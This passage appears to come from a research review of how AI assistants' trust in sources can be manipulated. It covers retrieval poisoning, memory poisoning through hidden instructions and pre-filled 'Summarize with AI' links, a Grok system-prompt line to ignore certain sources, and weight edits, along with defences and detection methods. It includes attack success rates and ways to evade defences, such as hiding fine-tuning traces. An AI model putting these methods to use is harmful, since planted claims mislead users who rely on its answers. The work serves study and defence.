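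The defence is weaker against an attacker who can plant several documents. Three false documents out of five would produce most of the answers. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) note in *Who Taught the Lie?* that RobustRAG fails when more than half of the documents are poisoned. The owner could therefore get around the defence with several ordinary pages, which may be easier to produce than one convincing page.

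Chen and colleagues compared it with two other defences. InstructRAG has the model explain how the documents support an answer, and TrustRAG tries to deal with conflicts between false and correct information. These are success rates without competing attackers:

| Attack method | No defence | InstructRAG | RobustRAG | TrustRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, without knowledge of the retriever | 73.8% | 86.8% | 75.8% | 5.2% |
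| AdvDecoding | 49.0% | 56.4% | 67.2% | 4.8% |
| GASLITE | 87.2% | 88.4% | 75.0% | 80.4% |

TrustRAG stopped most of the attacks in the first two rows but few of GASLITE's. InstructRAG made all three attacks slightly or considerably more successful. A model that has to explain its answer from mostly false documents can coherently explain the false answer.

Chang and colleagues tested another defence, AstuteRAG, in which the model compares the documents with its own knowledge before it answers. Averaged over their six models and three collections, it cut the success rate of AuthChain from 82% to 33%, and that of the single-document version of PoisonedRAG from 54% to 11%. The evidence and authority signals therefore made the attack about three times as successful against this defence. AstuteRAG would probably help less with questions about a rare disease, because the model would have little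 knowledge of its own to compare with the documents.

### Tracing a wrong answer

Other defences start after something has gone wrong. When a user reports a wrong answer, Zhang and colleagues' RAGOrigin system looks for the documents that caused it.

RAGOrigin first ranks the documents in the collection by similarity to the user's question and divides them into groups of five. It has the model answer from each group in turn and stops once half of the groups tested do not produce the reported answer. This usually leaves a few dozen documents to examine. RAGOrigin then scores each one on three things: its similarity to the question, how well it helps a second language model predict the question, and how strongly it leads that model to the reported answer. It averages the three scores and splits the documents into two clusters, and the higher-scoring cluster contains the suspected false documents.

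In the main tests, which covered nine attacks and five collections, RAGOrigin wrongly flagged at most 3% of the genuine documents it examined and missed at most 1% of the planted ones. Deleting the flagged documents cut the attacks' success rate to at most 1%. A search took about two seconds on powerful hardware and cost less than a tenth of a cent. RAGOrigin's accuracy hardly changed against three attacks that the researchers designed to evade it, for example by adding harmless text to each planted document.

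RAGOrigin depends on users reporting errors honestly, because it measures which documents produced an answer, not whether the answer is false. If the clinic's owner reported a correct dose as an error, RAGOrigin might flag the drug regulator's page. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suggest having a person check before deleting a document.

Somebody also has to notice the error, and a parent with no other information about the right dose has no reason to report the wrong one. Deleting the clinic's page would not stop its owner from publishing another false claim. To guard against that, the operator would have to keep a record of which sources had supplied false documents.

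### Weighting documents by their source

With such a record, an assistant could weight each document by its source's reliability. Suppose three unknown websites say that a dose is safe and a drug regulator says it isn't. A simple count favours the websites by three to one. But if each website is right 60% of the time and the regulator 90% of the time, Bayes' rule puts the probability that the dose is safe at about 27%, starting from even odds. Each website multiplies the odds by 1.5, and the regulator divides them by 9.

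These reliabilities are invented, and the calculation assumes that the websites make mistakes independently. An attacker can exploit that assumption by setting up more websites. With six, the probability would rise to 56%. If the assistant recognised that one person owned all six and counted them as a single source, the probability would fall to 14%.

An impostor could also exploit the weights. If the assistant mistook the owner's page for a second regulator's, that page alone would cancel out the real regulator's and bring the probability back to 50%. The assistant therefore needs to weight a document by where it was published, not by the institutions it names. Chang and colleagues make the related recommendation to assess the evidence and its origin instead of relying on a statement's apparent authority.

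If an operator estimates reliability from users' reports, false reports could lower an honest site's weight. Estimating it from how often sources agree isn't safe either, because an attacker's websites can all agree with one another. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found the same weakness in their training experiments.

### From test collections to the open web

The experiments gave attackers some advantages that a web publisher doesn't have. The researchers put their documents directly into the collection, while a publisher depends on a search engine to index and rank their pages. Search engines can also use signals that a text-matching retriever ignores, such as which other sites link to a page. An attack can still work when the attacker doesn't know the exact wording of the question. Chen and colleagues tuned attacks on five rewordings of each question and tested them on five others. PoisonedRAG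 succeeded 87% of the time in this test when there were no competing attacks and the attacker knew the retriever.

On the other hand, the test questions had established answers, often supported by genuine documents, but a publisher can choose a subject on which almost nothing else has been written.

This possibility is central to the dispute over the Pravda network, a large group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in many languages. Some researchers suspect that its operators publish so much partly to influence chatbots, a practice they call grooming. Others argue that chatbots cite the network mainly when people ask about subjects that few other sites cover. Both explanations could be true, since the operators could intend to influence chatbots but succeed only on those subjects.

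The explanations predict different results. If chatbots use these websites because few other sources cover a subject, they should stop once reputable outlets cover it. If the network's articles have influenced training, a chatbot should repeat their claims even with its search tool switched off. Neither result would show deference, which would require a chatbot to accept a claim more readily under the network's name than under an unknown site's name.

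Citations can't settle the dispute, because they show only that an article reached the model. An audit of chatbots should also record how the chatbot used the article in each answer and what else the search returned.

The same caution applies when a journalist or researcher publishes a page with an invented fact and an assistant repeats it. Such a test can show that a live search tool finds new pages quickly and that the assistant doesn't check them well. But if nobody else has written about the subject, the assistant has no other source to choose, so the test provides little evidence of how much it trusts the site.

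Testing whether an assistant defers to a particular site would require a few more pages. The researcher could publish harmless, conflicting claims on two sites, such as two opening years for a fictional museum, and ask the assistant which is right. The test would be repeated with other fictional museums, varying which site gave the earlier year. If the assistant received both pages each time and kept choosing the same site's version, its answers would show a preference for that site.

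## Writing trust into an assistant's memory or standing instructions

The clinic's owner can ask the assistant to trust him instead of working through web pages or training data. If the assistant saves a note that the clinic's website is a trusted source, it may read that note later when the father asks about his daughter's dose. An operator can put the same statement in the system prompt, where it will affect every customer.

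### How an assistant remembers

An assistant remembers by saving notes and reading them back in later conversations. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, divide this into three steps:

1. Writing. The model calls a memory tool during the conversation, as ChatGPT does, or a separate program reads the conversation and decides what to keep.
2. Retrieval. In a new conversation, the software picks the memories closest in meaning to the question, has a second model pick them, or includes them all.
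3. Use. The model reads those memories along with the question and answers.

A planted memory has to get through all three steps. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) explains why an outsider's text often gets through the first. Models can't reliably distinguish the user's words in the context from text that came from a web page or a tool. System prompts often include an instruction to save anything relevant or important, which leaves the choice to the model. When a conversation grows too long, the model summarises it, usually without any instruction to keep the user's statements separate from a website's. Most systems then store the result without checking it or reliably recording its origin.

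A web page's claim that the clinic is a trusted source can therefore become a note that the user trusts the clinic. In the next conversation, the model has only the note, not the page. A pre-filled link presents the outsider's words to the model as the user's own from the start.

### The "Summarize with AI" buttons

In February 2026, Microsoft reported that companies were using such links to promote themselves. Its researchers reviewed 60 days of AI-related web addresses in email traffic and found 50 different prompts, from 31 companies, designed to add promotional content to an assistant's memory. (An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026) gives the number of companies as over 50, apparently confusing the two figures.) The links were typically behind a button that offered to summarise a page with AI. Clicking it opened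 the user's assistant with a prompt to summarise the page and remember the company.

All the companies were real businesses, in fields including health, finance and legal services, and one sold security products. Some prompts instructed the assistant to remember a website as an authority, and others to cite it in future. The most aggressive prompts put whole passages of advertising into memory, which amounts to planting claims. Free software lets any website add such a button.

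Microsoft counted attempts but didn't report how often assistants stored the requests or how much the assistants' later answers changed. It showed an assistant listing a fictional website as a trusted source after one click, so the method has worked at least once. But Microsoft says that results varied between assistants and over time, and that in multiple cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier. The count covers only links in email, so it doesn't show how common the buttons are on the web.

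The trade publication Search Engine Journal criticised a site whose sharing buttons told ChatGPT to remember the site's domain without warning the user. The site's owner claimed that the buttons "train models" to associate a domain with a topic. Search Engine Land says that such buttons don't retrain models, change search rankings or guarantee citations. The clinic's owner would therefore have to persuade parents one at a time.

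### What a remembered preference changes

*From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (Hagar, 2026) measured part of what Microsoft left open. Hagar asked six current models five questions about the 2026 US midterm elections. For each question, a search tool returned the same ten articles in shuffled order. Some runs had no memory, and others included one remembered sentence, for example that the user likes to read a certain publisher. Hagar ran each combination of model, question and memory ten times, for a total of 3,000 runs.

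Naming a publisher in the assistant's memory raised its chance of appearing among the first three citations by 33 percentage points for left-leaning and centrist publishers and by 39 for right-leaning ones. GPT-6 Astra included a right-leaning publisher in 78% of answers when the memory named it, up from 24%. The Claude models already cited most of the ten articles, so the memory mainly moved the preferred publisher up the list of citations. A memory about the user's houseplant had no detectable effect.

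This is good evidence that one stored sentence can change which sources an assistant puts first. But Hagar wrote the memories himself and placed them directly before the question, so the experiment doesn't measure how often an outsider could get a memory stored. A real memory might also sit among dozens of others. And a user who likes a newspaper may well want to see it cited, so the models could have been following the user's taste without treating the newspaper as more reliable.

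### From a document to a later conversation

Pulipaka and colleagues tested all three steps on six models released in 2026. The test documents, such as news articles and legal filings, contained hidden requests to store false memories about the user. One version put the request in a fake user review. The other used wording that a language model had repeatedly revised after seeing why earlier attempts failed. The table covers memories about preferences, beliefs and similar matters, in systems where the model writes its own memories.

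| Model | Stored, fake review | Stored, refined wording | Retrieved for a related question | Used once retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3.0% | 99.4% | 94% | 42% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.2% | 99.8% | 92% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 64.2% | 91% | 69% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.4% | 88.6% | 90% | 83% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 62.8% | 95.0% | 91% | 78% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 79.0% | 96.2% | 95% | 85% |

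Across all three steps, the refined attack influenced 41% to 74% of conversations on related subjects and at most 1% of those on unrelated ones. That limit matters little to the clinic's owner, who only needs the note to surface when someone asks about the disease. His bigger problem is that a crude request almost never worked on the GPT and Claude models, as the first column shows. The researchers also tried the attack on the public websites of three assistants, using only cases that had already succeeded in the main experiment. It worked in 24 of 25 cases each on ChatGPT and Claude, and in 22 of 25 on Kimi.

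The design of the memory system also makes a large difference. Dash and colleagues ran the same model, GPT-OSS-120B, in two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes. When outside text contained an explicit instruction to remember something, Hermes stored it 43% of the time and OpenClaw 18%. Of the stored instructions, 86% influenced a later session in Hermes, compared with 44% in OpenClaw. Multiplying these rates gives the overall chance that an instruction was stored and influenced a later session, which is about 37% for Hermes and 8% for OpenClaw. Hermes loads its saved memory into the system prompt at the start of each session, while OpenClaw reads its memory only when the model searches it.

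Other memories can weaken the effect of a planted one. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) planted one instruction in a tool's output and tracked its effect on later tasks in five memory systems. When all the tasks came from one field, such as banking, agents carried out a refined instruction in 9% to 46% of tasks, depending on the system. When the tasks came from several fields and memory already held about 50 harmless conversations, they did so in 0% to 5% of tasks. Even then, the instruction took effect at least once in 45% of the runs in one system.

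*Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) similarly reports that a model accepted about 99% of the planted entries but rarely acted on them when it retrieved only three memories, because most of those were correct. The attack succeeded more often when the model retrieved ten. A father who has used his assistant for years may therefore be safer than a new user, unless the planted note is the only one about the disease.

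An outsider may not need to ask an assistant to remember anything. In *MEMORY Wins All* (2026), an agent summarised ordinary Reddit comments, kept the summary and later answered a question on the same topic. On average, 45% of its answers showed the bias being tested when its memory was empty, 55% after it had summarised all the comments and 73% after it had summarised only the biased ones.

### The operator's version

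An operator can skip the first two steps, because the system prompt is already in the context of every conversation. A well-known case involved Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. In February 2025, according to eWeek, a user asked Grok who spread the most disinformation on the social network X and had it print its instructions. One instruction was to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". A user quoted by the Latin Times said the line came from the part of the prompt that returns search results.

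Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, confirmed the instruction and told users on X that an employee had added it, thinking it would help, without checking with anyone at the company. He said the employee had come from OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet", that Musk was not involved, and that xAI reversed the change once people pointed it out (Fortune, 2025). He also called the change "obviously not in line with our values" (The Decoder, 2025). This is the company's own account. If it is accurate, one employee could change which sources Grok used for the public without a colleague's approval.

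This instruction excluded sources based on what they claimed. It ruled out a newspaper article that accused Musk of spreading misinformation but not the same newspaper's report on an earthquake, so it worked more like a search filter than like general distrust of a source. In *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in July on a second instruction that was closer to general distrust. It told Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased, which in terms of Bayes' rule lowers r for a whole class of sources.

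Users' accusations don't measure the effect of that instruction, but Hagar tested a related memory, which said that the user distrusted the mainstream media and was developing a theory about the integrity of the election. It shifted the first three citations to the right by about as much as a memory that the user was a Republican did. It also raised the share of answers citing an article with false or conspiratorial claims by an average of 6.3 percentage points. Most of that increase came from Claude Opus 5.5, whose share rose from 24% to 54%, while the three OpenAI models never cited such an article. The mention of a theory may have mattered as much as the distrust, and a model can cite an article to refute it.

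### Following the note or believing the site

A note or a system prompt can tell the assistant to trust a source, so the assistant may only be following that instruction. One way to test this is to put a claim on the trusted site that the model otherwise identifies as false. For example, the father's assistant could have a note that the clinic's website is the authority on the disease, and the website could include the claim that antibiotics kill viruses.

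By Bayes' rule, even a model that treats the clinic as right 99% of the time should reject a claim it rates as almost certainly false. If the assistant repeats the claim anyway, it is probably following the user's apparent wishes rather than deferring completely to the clinic, much as it would write formally for a user who prefers that.

A tester could extend this with claims that range from open questions to plain falsehoods. Deference should weaken as the claims become less plausible, but simple obedience should not. The father could also ask on behalf of a neighbour who has never heard of the clinic. An assistant that only respects his preference would then have less reason to follow the website, while one that believes what the website says should give the neighbour the same advice.

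None of these memory experiments included that test. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) has a similar one for recommendations, in which the user's remembered preference favours one option and decisive evidence favours another. The assistant counts as misled only if it still recommends the preferred option. Pulipaka and colleagues found that planted memories worked best when they resembled useful background, such as a preference or a requirement of the task. This finding is at least as consistent with the assistant obeying the memories as with it believing them.

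It may make little difference to the father whether the assistant trusts the website or only follows instructions. If the website gives a wrong dose for a rare disease, the model may lack the information to catch the error, and the assistant would pass on the same dose either way.

### Showing users what the assistant remembers

Microsoft advises people to check where a link leads before clicking it and to review their assistant's saved memories periodically. Copilot's users can delete individual memories or turn the feature off. But reviewing memories only helps if the father opens a settings page and recognises a bad entry, and he could easily mistake a note that he trusts a certain clinic for something he once said. Even a note about style can do harm, as *Remembered as Brief* (2026) found when a stored preference for short answers removed safety information from later ones. It would probably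 help more if the assistant showed each new memory, and the text that prompted it, before saving it.

### Separating the user's words from outside text

Developers can also mark outside text and tell the model never to form memories from it. Pulipaka and colleagues compared this approach with a plain instruction in the system prompt and with a longer instruction that an automatic procedure had refined against attacks. The figures show how often models still stored the planted memory.

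| Defence | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Kimi K2.6 | DeepSeek V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 99.8% | 64.2% | 88.6% | 95.0% | 96.2% |
| Plain instruction | 96.8% | 94.6% | 21.0% | 0.0% | 86.6% | 89.4% |
| Marked outside text | 69.6% | 4.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 4.8% | 78.8% |
| Refined instruction | 0.0% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 6.2% | 0.4% |

The refined instruction did best, and models still saved memories when users asked them to. But when the researchers adapted the attack to that instruction, Kimi's rate rose from 6.2% to 64.6% and GPT-5.5's from 1.2% to 15.2%. Marking kept both models' rates below 5%, even against adapted attacks.

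Neither defence would stop a "Summarize with AI" link if the software treats the pre-filled text as the user's own message. The software would have to label that text as coming from a link, or at least ask the user before saving memories from it.

### Filtering and ranking memories

Filters look for suspicious text before the assistant stores it. Microsoft suggests that companies search their email for links to AI assistants that contain words such as "remember" or "trusted source". This search should catch the prompts Microsoft found, but a marketer can reword them to avoid it. Dash and colleagues tested four filters designed to catch hidden instructions. The best caught 84% of attacks with explicit commands but only 43% of those that looked like ordinary facts or records.

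Plain falsehoods are even harder to filter out. Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, added 360 ordinary sentences with wrong facts about users to the memory system his own company builds. The system's filter refused none of them, and the assistant's accuracy on questions about past conversations fell from 85% to 30%. A filter can't detect that a user has 20 playlists rather than 15 unless it already has the correct number.

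Karunanidhi then tried ranking memories by origin. His system scores each memory on its similarity to the question and subtracts a penalty if it came from an untrusted channel, such as a web page. At the default setting, a planted memory could overcome the penalty by being 0.175 more similar to the question than a genuine one. The planted memories were worded like the questions, which made them 0.32 more similar, so the default penalty made no measurable difference.

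Karunanidhi raised the penalty on untrusted memories to 0.245. Similarity can add at most 0.45 to a memory's score, so an untrusted memory now needed a similarity advantage of about 0.54 (0.245 divided by 0.45) over a trusted one. This kept out most of the planted memories, and in a test where most untrusted content was harmless, accuracy rose from 32% to 70%. But when the correct information had come through an untrusted channel, the system retrieved it for none of the 120 questions, and accuracy fell to 4%. Karunanidhi suggests limiting how many untrusted memories can enter the context instead of lowering their scores, but he hasn't built this.

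Much of what the father's assistant has saved about a rare disease probably came from web pages, so a heavy penalty could hide the drug regulator's advice along with the clinic's. A note planted through a pre-filled link might avoid the penalty, because this system treats everything in the user's own messages as trusted.

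## How long the changes last and whether they can be found

How long a change lasts depends on where the attacker made it and on what other people later do to the model. The father can delete a planted note from his assistant's memory, but not something the model learned in training.

### Four kinds of durability

A planted claim can be durable in one respect and not in another:

1. It may survive challenge within a conversation. Most of the claims that Slocum and colleagues planted through documents did, while those they planted by editing did poorly.
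2. It may survive further training. A company that downloads an altered model will often fine-tune it for its own product, which can weaken or remove the change.
3. It may survive the deletion or refreshing of stored text. If the clinic takes down a page, a search engine may keep returning an old copy until it crawls the site again. A note that the assistant saved after reading the page stays in its memory even then.
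4. It may carry over to the next model. A developer who trains a new model from scratch doesn't reuse the old weights. But web pages, saved memories and system prompts are stored outside the model, so the new model can read the same text.

A planted claim could also reach the next model through its training data. The clinic's pages may still be online when the developer collects new text. OpenAI also trains new models partly on text from older ones, and that text may contain a false claim that an older model learned.

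### Edited facts after fine-tuning

The most detailed evidence on further training concerns edited facts. In *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Wen and Zhang (2025) edited GPT-2 XL and Llama3-8B, then fine-tuned them on unrelated material after removing any text that mentioned the tested facts. They compared how well the models retained 50 edited facts and 100 ordinary facts learned in pretraining. The table shows how many facts Llama3-8B still gave after fine-tuning on questions and answers.

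| Editing method | Edited facts | Ordinary facts |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 37.4% | 82.4% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 63.4% | 83.1% |
| MALMEN | 81.5% | 81.7% |

Every edit had worked before the fine-tuning, so ROME lost almost two thirds of its edits. MALMEN, in which a second network learns to calculate the changes to the weights, lost fewer, with its success rate falling from 100% to 81.5% during the fine-tuning. The figure for ordinary facts was similar, but it had already dropped from 100% to about 80% when Wen and Zhang edited the model, before the fine-tuning began. The similar figures therefore don't show that MALMEN plants facts as firmly as pretraining does.

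A model's confidence in an edited fact was a poor guide to whether the fact would last. In GPT-2 XL, ROME gave the edited answers an average probability above 99%, compared with about 60% for ordinary answers, but the ordinary answers survived fine-tuning better. ROME's edits outlasted those of the other methods when GPT-2 XL was fine-tuned on short factual statements in the same format as the edits, but they were among the least durable when it was fine-tuned on web text.

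*Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?* (Cheng, Youssef and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger study, covering 254 combinations of model, editing method, number of edits and kind of fine-tuning. The next table gives results for 1,000 edits from zsRE, a set of factual questions, followed by fine-tuning on common-sense questions. An edit succeeded if the new answer was the model's most probable one. LoRA trains a small set of added weights, while full fine-tuning changes all the original ones.

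| Model | Editing method | Success before fine-tuning | After LoRA | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 99.10% | 84.53% | 98.74% |
| GPT-J | AlphaEdit | 99.31% | 84.74% | 98.98% |
| GPT2-XL | MEMIT | 77.85% | 43.51% | 81.22% |
| GPT2-XL | AlphaEdit | 93.13% | 54.52% | 24.74% |
| Llama 2 7B | MEMIT | 51.38% | 46.52% | 10.22% |
| Llama 2 7B | AlphaEdit | 93.23% | 50.45% | 24.36% |

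To compare methods that start from different levels, divide the success rate after fine-tuning by the rate before:

retention = success after / success before

On Llama 2 with LoRA, this gives about 54% for AlphaEdit (50.45 / 93.23) and about 91% for MEMIT (46.52 / 51.38).

Cheng and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning removes AlphaEdit's edits more easily than MEMIT's. The gap is clearest in Llama 2. But in GPT-J, the two methods kept the same share of 1,000 edits after LoRA, and in GPT2-XL with 10,000 edits, AlphaEdit kept 41% and MEMIT 32%. High retention also doesn't mean that many planted claims survive. In Llama 2, MEMIT kept most of its edits, but only about half of them had worked to begin with, so an attacker would have ended up with slightly more successful edits by using AlphaEdit.

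Success rose after fine-tuning in four of the combinations with zsRE. Three of these involved full fine-tuning of GPT2-XL after MEMIT edits, and the rise was largest with 1,000 edits, from 77.85% to 81.22%. Cheng and colleagues think that edits made together can interfere, so that removing one lets another take effect. In an example from a different set of facts, they tried to change the actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English. The edited model answered "United States" at first, and "English" only after fine-tuning. But "English" is a very common answer to such a question, so the model may have given it by default.

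The sizes of these effects are uncertain because some of Cheng and colleagues' figures are inconsistent. For 10,000 AlphaEdit edits in GPT-J, they report that LoRA undid 25.27% of the successful edits. That should have lowered the success rate by at most 23 points, but their other table shows a fall of 40 points. In both studies, ordinary fine-tuning still often removed edits, even when it had nothing to do with the edited facts.

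Fine-tuning that removed the false answer didn't usually restore the true one. Wen and Zhang used ROME to make GPT-2 XL attribute Windows Mobile 6.5 to Apple. After two rounds of fine-tuning, the model's most probable answer was Intel, and Microsoft was not among its top three. Fine-tuning an edited model might therefore stop it from recommending the clinic but leave it recommending another that is no more likely to be right.

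### Why edits are easier to lose

Wen and Zhang suggest that pretraining spreads a fact over many layers, because the fact appears in many different wordings, while editing concentrates it in one layer or a few. They tested part of this explanation by fine-tuning only some of GPT-2 XL's 48 layers. Training the five layers centred on the edited one damaged edits the most. When they trained only the layers after the fortieth, edited facts lasted as well as ordinary ones. Ordinary facts lasted about equally well whichever layers they trained, as one would expect if those facts don't depend on a single layer.

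Cheng and colleagues found a similar difference in the models' internal activity. Editing changed it slightly, mostly from the edited layers onwards, while fine-tuning changed it much more and in all layers. They also suggest that AlphaEdit's edits may be fragile because it makes them in directions that the layer's existing knowledge doesn't use, to avoid disturbing that knowledge. Later training may then overwrite those directions without making the model perform worse. The researchers didn't test this explanation directly.

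They report that fine-tuning only the edited layers removed more edits than fine-tuning the whole model. This would be very useful to a defender, but the comparison may have used figures from a different model. After 100 AlphaEdit edits in Llama 2, edit success was 66% when they trained the edited layers, 72% when they trained the other layers and 98% when they trained all of them. The 98% is identical to the figure they give elsewhere for GPT2-XL, and the corresponding figure for 1,000 edits also matches GPT2-XL's. In their main results, training all of Llama 2's layers left success at between 48% and 66%. If the comparison figures are GPT2-XL's, training selected layers has no clear advantage.

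### What ends each kind of change

Other changes end in different ways, and the evidence on how long they last is thinner.

| Change | What ends it | Who can end it | Evidence on how long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight edit | Going back to a clean copy; further fine-tuning removes some edits | Whoever runs the edited copy | Fairly good for open models of up to 8 billion weights |
| Claim planted through training documents | Training on contrary evidence, or a new model trained without the documents | The developer, or an operator that fine-tunes its own copy | Moderate for one round of assistant training, weak for anything later |
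| Learned trust in a source | Probably training in which the source does no better than its rivals | The developer, or an operator that fine-tunes its own copy | Very weak, with no test after unrelated fine-tuning |
| Retrieved document | Removing it, or other pages that outrank it | The site's owner, the search engine or the operator | Mostly an inference from how retrieval works |
| Stored memory | Deletion, or a change to the memory system | The user or the operator | Good for later test sessions, weak for months of ordinary use |
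| System prompt | Rewriting it | The operator | Mostly an inference from how prompts work |

The best evidence on planted documents is the experiment by Zhang, Rando and colleagues, in which false comparisons persisted through the training that turned the models into assistants. The experiment doesn't show whether the comparisons would have survived a year of updates.

The gap matters most for learned trust in a source, because this is the change the clinic's owner wants. Krasheninnikov and colleagues provide a little evidence that it can last. The tags affected what their model learned in the second stage, so something from the first stage must have lasted until then. But the second stage used the same kind of definitions, which may have helped preserve the effect. Krasheninnikov and colleagues did not report fine-tuning a model on unrelated material and then testing its trust again, and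 neither did Song and colleagues or Sutradhar and Roger.

The results for edited facts may not apply to trust in a source. Trust that a model learned from thousands of varied examples might be spread over many layers, like ordinary knowledge, and last longer than an edit. It might also fade quickly if later training rewarded the model for ignoring the source's name. Targeted training can work when a developer knows the name, as it did when Song and colleagues used balanced product pairs for Amazon.

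A researcher could measure whether the trust survives further training by training a model to trust an invented clinic, running the three tests of deference, fine-tuning the model on unrelated questions, and running the tests again with new claims. An untampered copy would need the same fine-tuning, in case the fine-tuning itself changed how the model treats clinics in general.

### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

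A defender may be able to find out that someone has tampered with a model without knowing which claim to ask about. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared models before and after fine-tuning on a narrow subject. They gave both versions 10,000 ordinary web texts that had nothing to do with the subject, recorded the internal activity in a middle layer for the first five tokens, and calculated an average difference for each position:

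δⱼ = average of (activity after fine-tuning − activity before fine-tuning) at token j

This difference contained information about the training material. When the researchers translated it into words for a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, "culinary" was among the top results. They also added the difference to the fine-tuned model's activity while it wrote. When asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the model wrote about baking cakes instead.

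They then gave these results to an agent based on GPT-5, which had to work out the purpose of each model's fine-tuning. It examined 33 models with 1 to 32 billion weights. Fine-tuning on synthetic documents had planted false facts in 20 of them.

| What the agent could use | Identified the broad subject or aim | Identified much of the detail |
|---|---|---|
| Traces, and up to 5 questions to both versions | 91% | 30% |
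| Traces only | 82% | 24% |
| No traces, and up to 50 questions to both versions | 39% | 1% |

An auditor using this method might therefore discover that someone had trained a model on text about a rare disease, but would probably need to ask further questions to find the false dose. The method also requires a version of the model from before the tampering, which the auditor can usually download if the tampered model is a copy of a well-known open one. Earlier versions can also work. In tests on ten models, the agent did about as well when it compared the tampered assistant with the base model from before assistant training.

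Minder and colleagues think the traces are a form of overfitting. The training documents all share a subject, so a slight, constant bias toward that subject can improve the model's predictions. When they removed the difference from the activity of the three models they tested, all three got worse at predicting the training documents, and two got better at predicting ordinary text.

An attacker might also be able to hide the traces by mixing ordinary web text into the training data. Adding one ordinary text for every ten synthetic documents weakened the traces considerably, and with equal numbers of each, the agent no longer reliably identified even the broad subject. The mixing also made Llama 3.2 1B accept the false facts less, but this effect was much smaller in the other two models. Training on fewer documents weakened the traces too, but the false facts again took hold less well.

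An attacker might hide the traces without trying to, because mixing in web pages to prevent side effects, as Slocum and colleagues did, would probably weaken the traces too. Minder and colleagues found that broad training, such as turning a model into a chat assistant, left few or no traces, so this method would probably miss a small amount of poisoned text in a large and varied training set.

Training a model to trust a source might leave a different trace. If the documents covered many subjects but all named the clinic, the shared name might show up in the difference. One of the 33 models, from an experiment by Cloud and colleagues, had acquired a preference for cats by training only on sequences of numbers, and the agent discovered the preference from the traces alone. This suggests that the method can find a preference as well as a subject, although the evidence is a single model. The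 same experiment suggests that if developers train a model on text generated by an older one that prefers the clinic, deleting every mention of the clinic might not keep the new model from acquiring the preference.

### Finding edits

Detecting weight edits is easier when the defender has a list of suspicious facts. *Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024) introduced the task of telling edited facts from ordinary ones and points out that this can help show where a false claim came from. An edit would mean that someone changed the finished model, whereas poisoned pretraining data would point to an earlier stage. Mao and colleagues trained a classifier for this task on models' outputs and internal activity. It detected ROME and MEMIT edits with high accuracy but didn't work well on editing methods it hadn't been trained on, which would give an attacker with a new method an advantage.

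In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained part of a model to take an edited weight matrix as input and output the answer that the editor had planted, without using a list of facts or a copy of the original weights. After training on 600 edited matrices, it produced the right answer for 91% to 99% of new ROME edits, depending on the model. It was nearly as accurate for relations missing from its training, such as a person's occupation. Its accuracy was below 3% for AlphaEdit. The researchers think this is because AlphaEdit doesn't make the planted answer so much more probable than everything else.

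With their method, an investigator can recover only the planted answer, such as the clinic, and must still work out which question it belongs to. The investigator also has to know which layer to examine. In the older GPT models, an edit made the rows of the matrix so similar that the altered layer stood out, but this did not happen in Llama 3.

### Undoing edits

Youssef and colleagues also tried to remove edits without knowing what they were. Any matrix of weights can be written as a sum of simple parts, each with one column, one row and a size:

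W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

The parts are ordered by size σ, from largest to smallest. ROME adds one such part to the matrix, which is often large because it has to override what the model already knows. If the ordinary parts have sizes of 3 or less and the edit has size 10, deleting the largest part removes the edit and leaves almost everything else. But if the edit has size 0.5, a defender would have to delete many ordinary parts before reaching it.

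The table shows the best result for each model. An answer counted as restored if its first token matched the first token of the model's answer before the edit.

| Model | Editing method | Parts deleted | Original answers restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | ROME | 11 | 94.5% |
| GPT-J | ROME | 14 | 80.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | ROME | 15 | 80.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | ROME | 13 | 62.9% |
| GPT2-XL | AlphaEdit | 475 | 81% |
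| Llama 3 8B | AlphaEdit | 2,162 | 64% |

The researchers could pick the best number of parts to delete because they knew the original answers, which a defender wouldn't. This matters little for ROME, since deleting anywhere from 10 to 15 parts of the Llama 3 matrix restored 77% to 80% of answers. It matters more for AlphaEdit, where the best number was in the hundreds or thousands. In Qwen2.5, about a quarter of the planted answers remained even at the best setting. Llama 3 did as well on six general tests after the repair as before, so deleting 15 parts apparently did little harm.

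These results suggest that the old facts are still in the model, and they are more encouraging than those of Mao and colleagues, who say that weight edits are difficult to undo without the original model. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) found stronger evidence that the facts remain in *One Mask to Rule Them All*. They looked for a single set of weights that would undo many different edits when switched off. In GPT-2 XL, switching off 10% of the edited layer made the model prefer the original answer again for 82% of ROME edits that they hadn't used to choose the weights. Across three models and two methods, the figure was between 68% and 82%. The set can't have contained the answers, because it worked on facts that they hadn't used to choose it.

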